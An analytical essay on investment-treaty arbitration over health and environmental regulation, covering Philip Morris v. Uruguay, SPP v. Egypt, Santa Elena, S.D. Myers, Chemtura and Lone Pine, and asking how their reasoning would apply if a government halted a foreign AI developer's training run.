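Philip Morris did challenge the next two measures. In August 2008 the health ministry ordered companies to sell each brand in a single presentation, so Abal could sell Marlboro Red or Marlboro Gold, but not both. Officials believed that smokers still associated gold or blue packs with the old "light" cigarettes and thought them safer. Abal withdrew seven of its 13 variants, which had brought in about 20% of its sales in Uruguay. Then, in June 2009, a presidential decree enlarged the warnings from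 50% to 80% of the front and back, leaving 20% for the brand.

Philip Morris filed its claim in February 2010. It asked the tribunal to order Uruguay to withdraw the rules and pay for losses incurred until then, or alternatively to pay at least $22.3 million plus interest. It relied on four promises in the treaty: not to expropriate without compensation, to give fair and equitable treatment, not to impair investments by unreasonable or discriminatory measures, and to keep commitments made to investors.

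The tribunal dismissed every claim. It also ordered Philip Morris to pay the full cost of the arbitration and $7 million towards Uruguay's legal expenses, as IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* reports. The two sides spent about $27 million on the case, more than the company was asking for. Uruguay still had to cover part of its own legal costs, and it waited more than six years for the result.

### Why the company's loss was not an expropriation

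Article 5 of the treaty covered expropriation and any other measure with "the same nature or the same effect". Abal still owned or licensed its trademarks, so the company had to argue that the expropriation was indirect.

Uruguay replied that there was nothing to expropriate, because a trademark lets its owner stop other people from using a name but gives no right to use it. The tribunal accepted that a trademark gives no absolute right of use against the state. If scientists find that a food additive causes cancer, for example, the government must be able to ban it even though the manufacturer has registered its name. But the tribunal considered the trademarks property that a state could expropriate. The same distinction could apply to an AI developer's model weights, because the law may stop competitors from copying them without giving the developer a right to continue training.

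The tribunal quickly rejected the expropriation claim over the larger warnings, because Marlboro packs were still recognisable. The single-presentation rule raised what American lawyers call the denominator problem. Philip Morris argued that each variant was a separate investment and that Uruguay had destroyed seven of them. Uruguay compared the company to the owner of 13 buildings who can't use seven of them because they contain asbestos. It said the tribunal should ask how much losing the use of those seven reduced the value of all 13.

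The arbitrators thought the right approach depended on the facts of each case. They considered Abal's business as a whole because the rule had affected all of it and Abal had responded by changing prices across its range. They then asked whether the business had kept sufficient value, and it clearly had. Philip Morris admitted that Abal had become more profitable since 2011 and argued only that it would have earned even more without the rules. Its experts attributed the improvement to savings from closing the factory in Montevideo, which they said would have happened anyway. The tribunal held that losing part of the profit an investment would have made is not expropriation.

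A government that halts a training run would cite this reasoning if the developer could still sell older models or rent out its chips. But the tribunal compared the loss with Abal's business in Uruguay, not with Philip Morris's business worldwide. If a foreign developer's only asset in the country were a training cluster, a tribunal might compare its loss with the value of that cluster. The claim would then look much stronger, unless the developer could find another profitable use for the chips.

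### Police powers and their conditions

The first reason was enough to reject the expropriation claim, but the tribunal also held that both rules were a valid use of Uruguay's police powers and therefore not expropriation.

Philip Morris reasonably argued that a good purpose should not excuse a state from paying, because Article 5 lists public purpose and compensation as separate conditions of a lawful expropriation. The company also argued that police powers cover only matters such as law enforcement, public order and defence. The tribunal replied that it had to read the treaty together with customary international law, the rules that states follow as law even without a treaty. It traced the police powers doctrine through a 1961 draft convention from Harvard, a 1987 statement of US foreign relations law and a series of arbitral awards since 2000. In its view, Article 5 applies only if the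 state has expropriated something, and ordinary regulation to protect health is not expropriation.

The tribunal named three conditions that earlier awards had commonly imposed: the state must act in good faith to protect the public, it must not discriminate, and the measure must be proportionate to its aim. Uruguay met all three. It had adopted the rules to reduce smoking and applied them to every tobacco company, including the local market leader. The burden on Abal was limited, and the rules were "capable of contributing" to a fall in smoking.

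Uruguay did not have to prove that the rules had reduced smoking. The share of adults who smoked had fallen from about 32% in 2006 to under 20% in 2012, but both sides agreed that it was hard to separate the effect of one measure from those of the others. The same standard would help a government defend a training halt. The government could almost never prove that the halt had prevented a disaster, but it would only need to show that stopping the run could reduce a real danger.

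Proportionality would be harder for a government to show. In a footnote, the arbitrators mentioned two earlier cases in which tribunals had rejected claims over complete bans, one on a fuel additive in California and one on a pesticide in Canada. Those cases suggest that police powers can cover a ban. But the arbitrators stressed that Uruguay's measures were far less restrictive, because they limited the use of trademarks and left cigarettes on sale. A government could therefore cite the award for the general principle, but not to show that a much heavier burden is proportionate. Later tribunals may give the award weight but do not have to follow it.

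### Fair treatment and the margin of appreciation

Philip Morris argued that the rules were arbitrary and so breached the fair and equitable treatment standard. It said that Uruguay had no scientific evidence that the rules would work, that officials had not properly considered them, and that they had no reasonable connection to their aim.

Uruguay wanted the tribunal to apply a standard from the 1920s, under which a state breaches international law only if its conduct is outrageous or in bad faith. The tribunal thought the law had changed since then and that a state can treat an investor unfairly without acting in bad faith. For arbitrariness, it used the International Court of Justice's definition of an act that "shocks, or at least surprises, a sense of juridical propriety", which is still difficult for an investor to prove.

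The margin of appreciation, which is the room that a court or tribunal leaves to a state's own judgment of what its public needs, made the test harder to meet. The European Court of Human Rights often uses this idea, and Philip Morris argued that it applied only under the European Convention on Human Rights. The arbitrators held that it also applies to investment treaties, "at least in contexts such as public health". They said that tribunals should defer greatly to a government's judgment in such matters, unless the government acts irrationally or in bad faith.

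The tribunal applied this deference most clearly to the size of the warnings. It admitted that 80% was in one sense arbitrary, because Uruguay could equally have chosen 75% or 85%, but Uruguay had to set some limit. The tribunal would intervene only if the choice was "entirely lacking in justification or wholly disproportionate". A government could use the same argument to defend a threshold for large training runs. A developer whose run was slightly above the threshold could not win merely by showing that a higher one would have been just as sensible.

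The tribunal also tolerated rules that did not fit their purpose exactly. Philip Morris complained that the single-presentation rule removed packs whose colours had misled nobody. The rule also let Philip Morris's main competitor, the local company Mailhos, keep selling its former variants in nearly identical packs under new brand names, such as Madison and Ocean. The tribunal thought a new type of rule would naturally cover too much in some cases and too little in others.

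Philip Morris suspected that Uruguay had then enlarged the warnings to punish Mailhos. An official at the health ministry had proposed warnings covering 90% of the pack because companies kept getting around the rules. The tribunal found that the change came from the president's office and was not a punishment. It added that the ministry could reasonably see the new brands as a reason for further action. AI developers might similarly avoid a limit on large training runs by splitting one run into several smaller ones. If the government responded with a stricter rule, the developers would struggle to portray it as punishment.

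The arbitrators judged the rules by what Uruguay knew when it adopted them, although they also discussed later evidence. In surveys, the share of smokers who said warnings made them think about quitting rose from 25% before the change to about 30% afterwards (the tribunal gives 36% in another passage). The results for the single-presentation rule were less consistent. The share of smokers who wrongly believed light cigarettes to be less harmful fell from 29% to 15%, but 91% thought companies were selling the same cigarettes under different names. Philip Morris objected that the surveys measured opinions, not whether anyone had stopped smoking. The tribunal decided it didn't need to settle whether the rule had worked.

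This approach would protect a government that halted a training run on good evidence and later learned that the model was harmless. It would probably offer less protection if the government then extended the halt, because the developer could argue that each extension was a new decision.

### What a cigarette company could expect

Philip Morris also claimed that Uruguay had violated its legitimate expectations. Cigarettes had always been legal, Abal's trademarks had been in use for decades, and the government had encouraged it to invest. In 2002, for example, Uruguay's president had granted Abal tax breaks to increase production.

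The tribunal held that an investor can expect the law to stay the same only if the state has made a specific commitment to that effect, and it found that Uruguay had made none. A law that applies to everyone, such as trademark law, does not count as such a commitment. The tribunal added that investors should find out how the rules are likely to change before they invest. Sellers of harmful products have even less reason to expect the rules to stay the same. Given the international concern about tobacco, cigarette companies could expect only "progressively more stringent regulation".

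Uruguay had also pointed out that in 2004, the year it ratified the tobacco convention, Abal wrote to the health ministry to encourage effective regulation and proposed its own version. A government could likewise cite the AI industry's calls for regulation.

Under this test, even a ministry's letter approving a training site would help a developer only if it covered future rules, because permission to build a cluster does not include a promise never to restrict what runs on it.

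### What the tobacco convention did for Uruguay

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control dates from 2003 and had 180 parties by the time of the award. Under Article 11, states must ensure that warnings cover at least 30% of the main surfaces of a pack, and should aim for 50% or more. They must also prevent packaging that falsely suggests one tobacco product is less harmful than another. In November 2008 the parties adopted guidelines recommending that warnings cover more than half of the pack and as much of it as possible.

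Switzerland had signed the convention but never ratified it. The tribunal said this might have prevented Uruguay from using the convention to excuse a breach of the investment treaty, but Uruguay did not need an excuse if it had not breached the treaty. The tribunal therefore used the convention as a point of reference for deciding whether Uruguay's rules were reasonable, and Philip Morris's lawyers did not object. A government could use an AI agreement in a similar way, even if the investor's home country had refused to sign it.

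The convention helped show why Uruguay had acted. Uruguay's 2008 tobacco law cited the convention and used much of its language, and both disputed rules were based on that law. This made it difficult for Philip Morris to argue that health was a pretext.

The convention also provided evidence. Philip Morris complained that Uruguay had not carried out its own studies. The tribunal answered that Uruguay did not have to, because the convention and its guidelines were based on scientific research and Uruguay had taken part in the discussions that produced them. The arbitrators thought it especially important that a country with limited technical resources be able to rely on such work. That reason would not help a country such as the United States, which can test AI models itself. If it halted a training run because of a general international report, a tribunal might well ask why it had not examined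 the model.

The tribunal also cited the tobacco industry's internal records and a 2006 US judgment that cigarette companies had deliberately misled smokers about "light" and "low tar" brands. It accepted written submissions from the WHO and its regional organisation for the Americas, both of which supported the two rules. It refused an application from the campaign group Avaaz, which had applied late and offered no special expertise. A government defending a training halt would have good reason to ask an international body with technical knowledge of AI for a submission, and to quote the developer's own safety tests.

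Finally, the convention gave investors notice that stricter rules were likely. This was its least convincing use, because Philip Morris had bought Abal 24 years before the convention existed. A developer that bought its chips in late 2026, after several international calls for limits on AI, would find it harder to argue that it had no notice. But those calls are much vaguer than the tobacco convention about what governments should do.

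The McCabe Centre, a research centre on law and cancer, welcomed the ruling. Its paper *The Award on the merits in Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016) describes the ruling as a strong affirmation of the right to regulate and says that the tribunal gave the convention significant weight. That is a fair reading, although the tribunal did not give the convention equal weight for both rules.

### The rule that no other country had

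The convention and its guidelines directly supported large warnings, but neither mentioned a limit of one presentation per brand, and no other country had adopted one. Gary Born, the arbitrator appointed by Philip Morris, agreed with the others that the 80% rule was fair but dissented on the single-presentation rule, which he considered arbitrary and disproportionate.

Much of Born's argument concerned how Uruguay had made the rule. The ministry's draft order of 25 July 2008 did not contain it. The ministry's tobacco programme added it to a new draft on 28 July, and the text went to the minister for approval a few days later. When Philip Morris asked for the ministry's records of its deliberations, Uruguay produced five emails announcing meetings and a page from a personal calendar, none of which mentioned the rule. Officials testified that they had discussed it with an expert commission,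 which thought Uruguay was not ready for packs with no branding. Born gave this testimony little weight because the events had taken place eight years earlier and he thought real meetings would have left written records.

He accepted that tribunals should usually defer to regulators, but he thought the case for deference was weaker when there was no sign that the regulators had used their expertise. An international standard could have made up for the missing study, but none existed on this point. Experts around the world had studied tobacco packaging for years without proposing such a rule, and he saw this as a reason to examine the rule more carefully.

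The other two arbitrators, Piero Bernardini and James Crawford, admitted the records were thin and called the rule something of a "bright idea". But they held that a state may be the first to adopt a rule if the rule has some rational basis and does not discriminate. They found a rational basis in the evidence that smokers wrongly believed some variants to be safer. The convention required states to prevent that false impression and let them decide how. The WHO acknowledged that Uruguay was alone in banning variants for this reason, but said the evidence supported Uruguay's reasoning.

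The majority's answer is persuasive on novelty, since otherwise no state could go first, but less persuasive on the evidence. The majority said that the convention and its guidelines made further studies unnecessary for both rules, but Uruguay adopted the single-presentation rule three months before the guidelines were adopted. Research showing that smokers misunderstand coloured packs also does not show that limiting each brand to one pack will correct the misunderstanding. The majority could fairly reply that Uruguay had helped to draft the guidelines, which went on to recommend a stricter measure, a ban on logos and brand colours.

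A training halt would resemble the single-presentation rule if an international body had warned of a danger without recommending a halt. The government could still win, as Uruguay did, but it would need better records than Uruguay had. It could answer much of Born's criticism with even a short memorandum, written before the order, explaining the danger and why a milder measure would not be enough.

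### Two courts that contradicted each other

Born also disagreed about Uruguay's courts. In September 2009 Abal asked the Supreme Court to strike down the law behind the 80% warnings, arguing that parliament could not let the executive decide their size. Six months later, while that case was pending, Abal asked Uruguay's separate administrative court to cancel the 80% decree. The administrative court waited for the Supreme Court, which upheld the law, reasoning that it did not allow the executive to require more than 50%. The administrative court then upheld the decree, reasoning that the law did allow the executive to require 80%.

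Abal had lost twice, for opposite reasons. Born considered this a denial of justice, a failure by a country's courts so serious that it breaches international law. His reason was that no court was left to decide whether the law, as the administrative court had read it, was constitutional. The majority called the outcome "unusual, even surprising" but thought it was not a denial of justice.

Philip Morris also objected to the administrative court's judgment on Abal's challenge to the single-presentation rule, which copied long passages from a judgment about British American Tobacco and in places referred to that company's trademarks. The tribunal criticised the court's procedure but found that it had dealt with the substance of Abal's arguments.

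A state that halts training under an old law written for something else could realistically face contradictory rulings, because different courts may disagree about whether the law covers AI. A developer should raise the contradiction with the local courts before going to arbitration, since tribunals generally expect investors to use the available appeals before claiming a denial of justice.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

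Philip Morris accepted that smoking is dangerous, and cigarettes kill up to half of long-term users. The two sides were arguing about the remedy, and the tribunal deferred to Uruguay's choice of response to what it called "an acknowledged and major public health problem". A government that halts a training run would probably have to establish the danger as well. An international finding could help, but a finding about an unfinished AI model would be largely a forecast, while the tobacco convention reflected decades of research on people who had already died.

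How much this matters depends on why the government halted training. If tests showed that a model could break into well-defended computer networks, the government would have measurements that other experts could check. It would have much less evidence if it feared that a future version might escape human control. A tribunal might still defer to the government in that case, but the Uruguay award gives only limited support for doing so.

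The difference in the size of the loss is at least as important. The arbitrators mentioned the limited effect on Abal when they discussed expropriation, proportionality, fair treatment and legitimate expectations. Abal never had to stop selling cigarettes, whereas a long training halt could remove nearly all the value of an unfinished model and leave an expensive cluster without its intended use. A closer equivalent to Uruguay's rules would be an order to publish safety warnings, or to withdraw some versions of a model while others stayed on sale.

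Uruguay's rules also applied to the whole industry, and a rival several times Abal's size had to print the same warnings. A government that halted one foreign developer's training run while a domestic competitor continued a similar one would have to explain the difference before it could rely on its police powers. Test results showing that only the foreign developer's model was dangerous might be enough.

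## Four treaty cases in which the state relied on an international rule

Uruguay joined the tobacco convention four years before it adopted the first of its disputed rules, and the convention helped it win its case. Egypt, Costa Rica and Canada have also cited international agreements to defend themselves against foreign investors. Egypt and Costa Rica had to pay compensation. Canada lost a case about toxic waste and won one about a pesticide.

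Only the two claims against Canada came under a treaty that protected investors, the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). In the Egyptian case, the arbitrators found that Egypt had consented to arbitration in its own investment law, and Costa Rica agreed to arbitrate a single dispute. But the arbitrators in both of these cases applied international law on expropriation, so lawyers often cite the two awards in treaty claims.

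### The resort beside the pyramids

In September 1974 Egypt's tourism minister, a state-owned tourism body and the Hong Kong company Southern Pacific Properties (SPP) signed an agreement to develop resorts near the pyramids of Giza and on the Mediterranean coast. SPP would own 60% of a joint venture at the pyramids, and the state body would contribute the right to use the land. Construction began in July 1977. The joint venture laid roads and water mains and started work on artificial lakes and a golf course. By May 1978 it had sold 386 building plots for $10.2 million.

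Opponents said the resort threatened undiscovered antiquities, and the Egyptian parliament held an inquiry. The national antiquities authority then confirmed that part of the construction area contained ancient remains. On 27 May 1978 the culture ministry declared the land public property because of its antiquities, and the next day the investment authority withdrew its approval for the resort.

Egypt later argued that UNESCO's World Heritage Convention had obliged it to cancel the project. Under the convention, states promise to protect important sites on their territory and nominate them for an international list. Egypt had ratified the convention in February 1974, before it signed the agreement with SPP, but did not nominate the pyramid fields until February 1979, nine months after the cancellation. The World Heritage Committee accepted the nomination later that year.

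In ICSID's May 1992 *Award on the Merits*, two of the three arbitrators held that the convention neither justified the cancellation by itself nor removed SPP's right to compensation. They reasoned that each state chooses which sites to nominate, so Egypt had no binding duty to protect this site until the committee listed it.

The tribunal accepted that Egypt's concern for the antiquities was genuine, mainly because of the culture ministry's 1978 decree. It did not go as far as SPP, which had suggested that the convention was an excuse Egypt had thought of afterwards. It held that Egypt was fully entitled to cancel the resort, which SPP had never disputed. SPP wanted payment for what it had lost, and the tribunal agreed that even a lawful expropriation requires compensation.

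Egypt also denied that it had expropriated anything. It argued that the state had not acquired SPP's rights, and that under Egyptian law only rights in land could be expropriated. The tribunal replied that international law also protects contractual rights, however a country's own law defines expropriation. The state body had "irrevocably" transferred the right to use the land to the joint venture, and SPP, as a shareholder, lost the benefit of that right.

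Egypt also could not rely on mistakes by its own officials. It argued that some of the approvals, perhaps even a presidential decree, were invalid under Egyptian law. The tribunal answered that officials had presented them to SPP as government acts and that SPP had invested on that basis. An AI developer could use the tribunal's reasoning if a ministry signed an agreement to host its training cluster and the government later said the ministry had no authority to do so.

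The size of the award depended much more on the convention. SPP claimed $41 million, based on a discounted cash flow calculation, for its share of the joint venture. This method involves forecasting a business's profits for each future year and reducing the later ones, because money that arrives later is worth less today. SPP's forecast covered 18 years.

The tribunal refused to use the forecast, first because the project was too young. The joint venture had sold only about 6% of its plots, so nearly all the sales in the forecast were hypothetical. The tribunal added that even a reliable forecast would have to stop at the 1979 listing. Selling plots on the protected land after that would have been illegal under international law, and an investor cannot claim profits from an illegal business.

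The tribunal instead awarded SPP the money it could prove it had spent, plus $3.1 million for the lost opportunity to make the resort a success. It calculated the $3.1 million by taking SPP's 60% share of the revenue from plots already sold, about $6.1 million, and subtracting the roughly $3 million that SPP had spent on capital contributions and development. The method was rough because the joint venture itself had spent more than $9.5 million on development, so its sales revenue was not profit.

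The full award was $27.7 million. About $14.4 million of it was interest and an adjustment for inflation over 14 years, and $5.1 million was for legal and accounting costs. Egypt applied to have the award annulled, and the two sides settled in 1993 before there was a ruling.

A developer with a half-trained model would find it at least as hard as SPP did to prove future profits. If a binding international ban on such training runs took effect a few months after the halt, the state could also argue that the developer's lawful profits would have ended when the ban began.

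The tribunal acknowledged that the listing was "somewhat belated", as Egypt had nominated the site itself when the dispute was already under way. It gave the listing effect because Egypt's actions in 1978 showed the same concern. A developer might object that a state should not be able to reduce its debt through its own later act. That objection would be stronger against a government that halted training for commercial reasons and then campaigned for an international ban. An advisory report would not be enough in any case, because it would not make the training unlawful.

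### The forest in Costa Rica

Santa Elena is a stretch of tropical dry forest in north-western Costa Rica, with more than 30 kilometres of Pacific coast. A company owned mainly by American citizens bought it in 1970 for about $395,000 and planned to build a tourist resort and homes there. On 5 May 1978 the government expropriated the land by decree to enlarge a neighbouring national park. It said in the decree that the park was too small to support stable populations of pumas and jaguars, and that sea turtles laid their eggs on Santa Elena's beaches.

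The company accepted the expropriation but disputed the compensation. Costa Rica offered about $1.9 million, based on its own appraisal, and the company wanted $6.4 million. They were still arguing in the 1990s, when the United States held up a $175 million development bank loan to Costa Rica under a law that protects American owners whose property a foreign state has taken. Costa Rica agreed to arbitration in 1995.

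Costa Rica gave the tribunal detailed evidence of its international duty to preserve the site, including testimony from a biologist about the forest and from a diplomat about the effort to list the area as world heritage. The tribunal decided it did not need to analyse this evidence. It held that a state may take property to protect the environment but must pay for it as it would for any other taking: "The international source of the obligation to protect the environment makes no difference" (ICSID's *Final Award* (2000)).

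The tribunal wrote that sentence, which investors' lawyers like to quote, in a narrow dispute. Costa Rica had expropriated the land directly, by decree, and accepted that it owed the fair market value. The tribunal therefore had no reason to consider whether an international duty could help show that a restriction on use was ordinary regulation rather than expropriation. The tribunal in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* considered that question 16 years later and found for the state.

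Another passage would be more useful to a halted developer. The company had kept possession of Santa Elena throughout the dispute and argued that the decree only announced an intention to expropriate. The tribunal disagreed, because from the day of the decree the company could no longer build its resort or sell the land for a significant price. It said a state can take property without acquiring title if it deprives the owner of the property's economic use for more than a passing period, and that the effect on the owner matters more than the government's intention.

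A developer could compare this with a cluster that it still owns but can no longer use for training. The comparison is imperfect because Costa Rica had formally decided to acquire the land, whereas a government that halts training normally has no plan to acquire the chips. But the passage would help the developer if a "temporary" halt continued year after year and the cluster had no other use.

The date of the taking greatly affected the compensation. The company claimed just over $40 million, which it said was the land's value in the late 1990s, ignoring all the environmental laws passed since 1978. The tribunal valued the land as of May 1978, which excluded two decades of rising prices but also kept the later environmental laws from reducing the value.

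The tribunal had little evidence of the 1978 value apart from the two appraisals. It settled on $4.15 million, exactly halfway between them, though it did not say that it had split the difference. It then added compound interest, reduced because the company had kept some use of the land, and ordered Costa Rica to pay $16 million in total. Interest made up nearly three-quarters of that sum. The award does not state an interest rate, but the increase is equivalent to about 6.4% a year.

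### PCB waste and the Canadian border

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used to insulate electrical equipment. They break down very slowly, so countries that stopped making them still had to destroy large stocks. S.D. Myers, a family company in Ohio, extracted PCBs from old transformers, and in 1993 the family set up a Canadian company to find customers. Most of Canada's PCB waste was in Ontario and Quebec. The only serious Canadian competitor, Chem-Security, treated waste in Alberta, several thousand kilometres away, so S.D. Myers expected to be much cheaper.

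The United States had banned PCB imports since 1980. On 26 October 1995 its Environmental Protection Agency told S.D. Myers that it would stop enforcing the ban against the company in mid-November. Canada's environment minister, Sheila Copps, responded on 16 November with an order that stopped nearly all exports of PCB waste. She signed it again four days later to correct a procedural error. Canada reopened the border in February 1997.

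Canada defended the ban by citing the Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty on trade in hazardous waste. The convention requires states to provide enough disposal facilities at home, as far as possible, and to minimize shipments across borders. It also bars trade in such waste with countries outside the convention without a separate agreement. The United States had signed the convention but never ratified it.

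The arbitrators found that the rest of the convention weakened this defence. The duty to minimise shipments applies only as far as is consistent with "environmentally sound and efficient management", and for many Canadian owners of PCBs the nearest suitable plant was in Ohio. Canada and the United States had also signed a separate agreement in 1986, which recognised that sending waste to the nearest plant might mean sending it across the border. Canada said it had been unsure whether the agreement covered PCBs, but it asked the United States only after imposing the ban, and was told that it did.

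Under NAFTA, the Basel Convention would take priority in a conflict between the two once all three NAFTA countries had ratified the convention, which had not happened. Even then, a state with several equally effective ways to meet its duties under the convention would have to choose the one that conflicted least with NAFTA.

The government's internal papers damaged its case even more. In a briefing note, environment officials had recommended an open border as a sound way to destroy some of Canada's PCBs. One of those officials warned on 27 October that an emergency order was not viable because the government could not show a significant danger to health or the environment. Three days later, the director of the department's hazardous waste branch listed the arguments for and against closing the border. The only argument for closing it was that this would protect the Canadian industry's investment.

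The minister had promised Canadian waste companies that she would close the border if the Americans opened it. In a draft letter to Chem-Security's representative, someone crossed out a reference to the promise and wrote, "I don't want to put the commitment down on paper". In parliament and in a speech on the day of the first order, the minister said PCBs should be handled "in Canada by Canadians".

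The official who had given the warning on 27 October later had to write a justification for the ban. In his note of 15 November, he wrote that exports would be consistent with the 1986 agreement. The next day, he removed the reference to that agreement and relied on the Basel Convention.

In the first decision in *S. D. Myers Inc. v. Government of Canada*, dated 13 November 2000, the arbitrators found no legitimate environmental reason for Canada's ban on exporting PCBs and thought its main purpose was to protect Canadian companies from American competition. Canada argued that the ban treated everyone alike because nobody could export PCBs. The arbitrators looked instead at its practical effect. It stopped S. D. Myers, which treated waste in Ohio, but left its Canadian competitors in business. They found that this breached NAFTA's requirement to treat foreign investors no worse than domestic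 ones in similar circumstances. A majority also found a breach of the requirement of fair and equitable treatment.

The arbitrators were more sympathetic to Canada's aim of keeping its own PCB disposal industry. If every customer sent its waste to Ohio, the Canadian plants might close, and Canada would have nowhere to destroy PCBs if the Americans shut the border again. The arbitrators accepted that this aim was legitimate, but said Canada could have supported the industry in other ways, such as by giving it government contracts or subsidies.

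The company lost its expropriation claim. The arbitrators regarded the closed border as a delay to its business, and nobody had acquired its property. An AI developer that lost several months of training might get the same result.

The company had claimed US$53 million, according to Global Affairs Canada's case summary, *NAFTA*, and received C$6.9 million in damages and costs. It could not have exported waste for long anyway, because an American court ruling closed the border again in July 1997. In February 2001, Canada asked its Federal Court to review the award (Government of Canada's *Dispute Settlement*), and the court rejected the challenge in 2004.

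Environmental groups were angry about the decision. A statement published by the American campaign organisation IATP (2000) called it the first known case of a trade treaty openly undermining an environmental agreement, and said the Basel Convention justified the ban. The groups had a point about Canada's duty to maintain disposal plants, but the convention didn't require Canada to close this border, and Canada's own experts had seen environmental benefits in opening it.

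A similar problem could arise if a government cited an international finding about dangerous AI models but halted only a foreign developer's training run. The tribunal could ask for the ministry's emails. If they showed that a domestic rival had asked for the halt and that the government's technical staff had advised against it, the finding would do little to help the government. The developer would also argue that the government should have tried a milder measure, such as outside testing or tighter security for the weights. That argument would be weaker under some other treaties, because the preference for the least restrictive measure came partly from NAFTA's aim of promoting open trade.

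### The pesticide lindane

Canada was more successful in *Chemtura v. Canada*, which a NAFTA tribunal decided in August 2010. Chemtura, an American chemical company, sold products containing lindane, an insecticide that Canadian farmers used to protect canola seed. Lindane persists in the environment and can travel long distances through the air.

The dispute began in the late 1990s, when the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that Canadian canola seed treated with lindane could not lawfully enter the United States, where lindane was not approved for canola. Canadian growers feared losing exports, and the manufacturers agreed in 1998 to phase out the use of lindane on canola.

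Canada's pesticide regulator, the Pest Management Regulatory Agency, started a special review of lindane in March 1999. In October 2001 it concluded that the risk to workers who handled the chemical or planted treated seed was unacceptable. It offered manufacturers time to sell their remaining stock if they voluntarily withdrew their products. Chemtura, one of the manufacturers, refused the offer, and the agency ended its registrations in early 2002. Chemtura sought about US$80 million in compensation.

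Chemtura argued that the scientific review was a pretext for settling the trade dispute. A similar argument had succeeded in the PCB case, and the timing gave Chemtura's claim some support. But the arbitrators found no bad faith. They concluded that the regulator had carried out the review as part of its normal work and because of Canada's international commitments.

The main commitment was a 1998 protocol on persistent pollutants under a regional convention on air pollution. The protocol still allowed the use of lindane on seed, but it required the parties to reassess the permitted uses. This gave Canada a good reason to examine lindane but did not require a particular finding. A stricter rule followed in 2009, when the parties to the Stockholm Convention agreed to end the use of lindane in farming. By then Canada had withdrawn Chemtura's products and the arbitration was under way.

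The regulator's own review therefore mattered more than the protocol. It covered the particular products, who was at risk and how they were exposed. Chemtura disputed the science, but the arbitrators said it was not their job to decide whether a specialised regulator's scientific conclusion was right. They examined whether the regulator had acted in good faith and followed a fair procedure.

The procedure had some faults. Chemtura complained that the regulator told it too late that the review would concentrate on risks to workers, leaving it too little time to respond. It asked for an independent board of review, which heard evidence from both sides and reported in 2005. The board found the regulator's scientific conclusions broadly acceptable, but criticised parts of the process and said the regulator should have given more thought to ways of reducing the risk. The regulator then had different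 scientists re-evaluate lindane, invited Chemtura to submit information, and reached the same overall conclusion.

The arbitrators judged this process as a whole. Chemtura knew about the first review and could take part in it, and the board and the second evaluation gave it more chances to make its case. Any faults in the first review were not serious enough to breach NAFTA.

The arbitrators also rejected the expropriation claim. Lindane products made up a fairly small part of the Canadian business's sales, so Chemtura had not lost most of its investment. The arbitrators added that the withdrawal was in any event a valid use of Canada's police powers. They ordered Chemtura to pay the costs of the arbitration and half of Canada's legal costs, about C$2.9 million.

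A government would find it hard to copy this procedure for a training halt, because the lindane review took two and a half years and a training run may finish within a few months. The government would probably have to stop the run first and complete its review later. The Chemtura award gives some support for correcting a hurried procedure afterwards, but Canada had finished one scientific review before it ended the registrations. A government that halted training without any prior assessment would have a better case if it heard the developer within days and arranged for experts uninvolved in the original decision to test the model.

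### Why Canada won only the lindane case

The cases differ most clearly in whether the state took property or regulated it. Costa Rica took land, and Egypt took back the right to use land that a state body had promised to SPP's joint venture. Once the arbitrators found that these were expropriations, the states' good reasons made them lawful but did not remove the duty to pay compensation. Canada only restricted what the two American companies could do, so it had no general duty to pay, and its reasons could decide the outcome.

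Most training halts would fall on Canada's side of this line. But the Egyptian case is a warning to governments that act as business partners. If a state formed a joint venture with a foreign developer, gave it a long lease on public land for a cluster, and then cancelled the lease because of an international finding, the developer could argue that its position was much like SPP's.

When a state regulates, it matters whether the state really acted on the danger it cites. Canada could point to an environmental treaty in both of its cases, but both bans also suited a commercial interest, waste companies in one and canola growers in the other. Its lindane defence succeeded because the regulator had evidence of a risk to workers and no record showed that the regulator had invented the risk. Egypt and Costa Rica had to pay even though the tribunal in Egypt's case accepted that the concern for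 antiquities was genuine and nobody doubted that Costa Rica wanted a larger park.

The domestic review has to support the measure as well. Staff at Canada's environment department had studied PCB exports and mostly favoured them, so their work became evidence for the investor. In the lindane case, by contrast, two teams at the regulator separately found the risks unacceptable. A government should therefore ask its own technical staff to examine the model before it halts a training run because of an international finding, and it should be prepared for a tribunal to read what they write.

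Even a government that did all this could not be sure of winning as Canada did in Chemtura. Chemtura lost a small part of its Canadian business, while a foreign developer whose only Canadian asset was a training cluster might lose nearly everything it had there. The arbitrators gave the size of the loss and Canada's police powers as separate reasons for rejecting the expropriation claim, so they did not have to decide whether a careful review would justify a near-total loss without compensation.

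## Bans adopted on precaution or policy: shale gas, mountain mining and coal

Governments have also stopped projects that no international body had examined. Quebec cancelled permits to explore for gas under the St Lawrence River, Colombia barred mining in high mountain wetlands, and the Netherlands banned coal in power stations. Colombia and the Netherlands could at least cite general environmental commitments. The companies won no damages in the main rulings, although one tribunal found that Colombia had treated a mining company unfairly.

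### Gas under the St Lawrence

In 2006 Forest Oil, then the parent of the American company Lone Pine, agreed with a Quebec company, Junex, to explore for shale gas on four blocks of land beside the river. Junex later obtained a fifth permit for 13,541 hectares under the river itself, and Lone Pine's Canadian subsidiary acquired the right to explore there. Quebec did not allow drilling in the river, so the plan was to drill down from the shore and then sideways beneath the riverbed.

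Quebec had little evidence about that stretch of river. In July 2010 consultants delivered a preliminary report on oil and gas drilling further downstream, in the estuary and the Gulf of St Lawrence. The government announced a ban there in September and extended it to the river in November. In February 2011 a public inquiry into shale gas recommended a fuller study of the industry. On 12 May 2011 the government appointed a committee to oversee that study and, the same day, introduced a bill to cancel the permits under the river.

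The bill passed unanimously in June. It cancelled nine permits, reduced the area of 20 others and expressly ruled out compensation. The natural resources minister, Nathalie Normandeau, told the industry's representative that his legal arguments for compensation were "quite justified", but that citizens would not have appreciated payments to gas companies, given the strong feelings about the subject.

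Lone Pine claimed US$103.6 million from Canada under NAFTA. The tribunal dismissed the whole claim in its November 2022 award, published by ICSID, though one arbitrator disagreed about compensation.

On expropriation, the tribunal treated the river permit and Lone Pine's four other permits as one investment. Lone Pine had acquired its rights on land and under the river through connected agreements, had spent one sum on both, and would have reached the gas under the river from the land. It could still use the other four permits, and it had conceded at the hearing that it would lose if all five were considered together. The tribunal quoted an earlier award on the risk that investors could otherwise prove expropriation by "slicing its investment as finely as the particular circumstances required". A tribunal would probably reason the same way if a government halted an AI developer's largest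 run but let it continue smaller ones on the same cluster.

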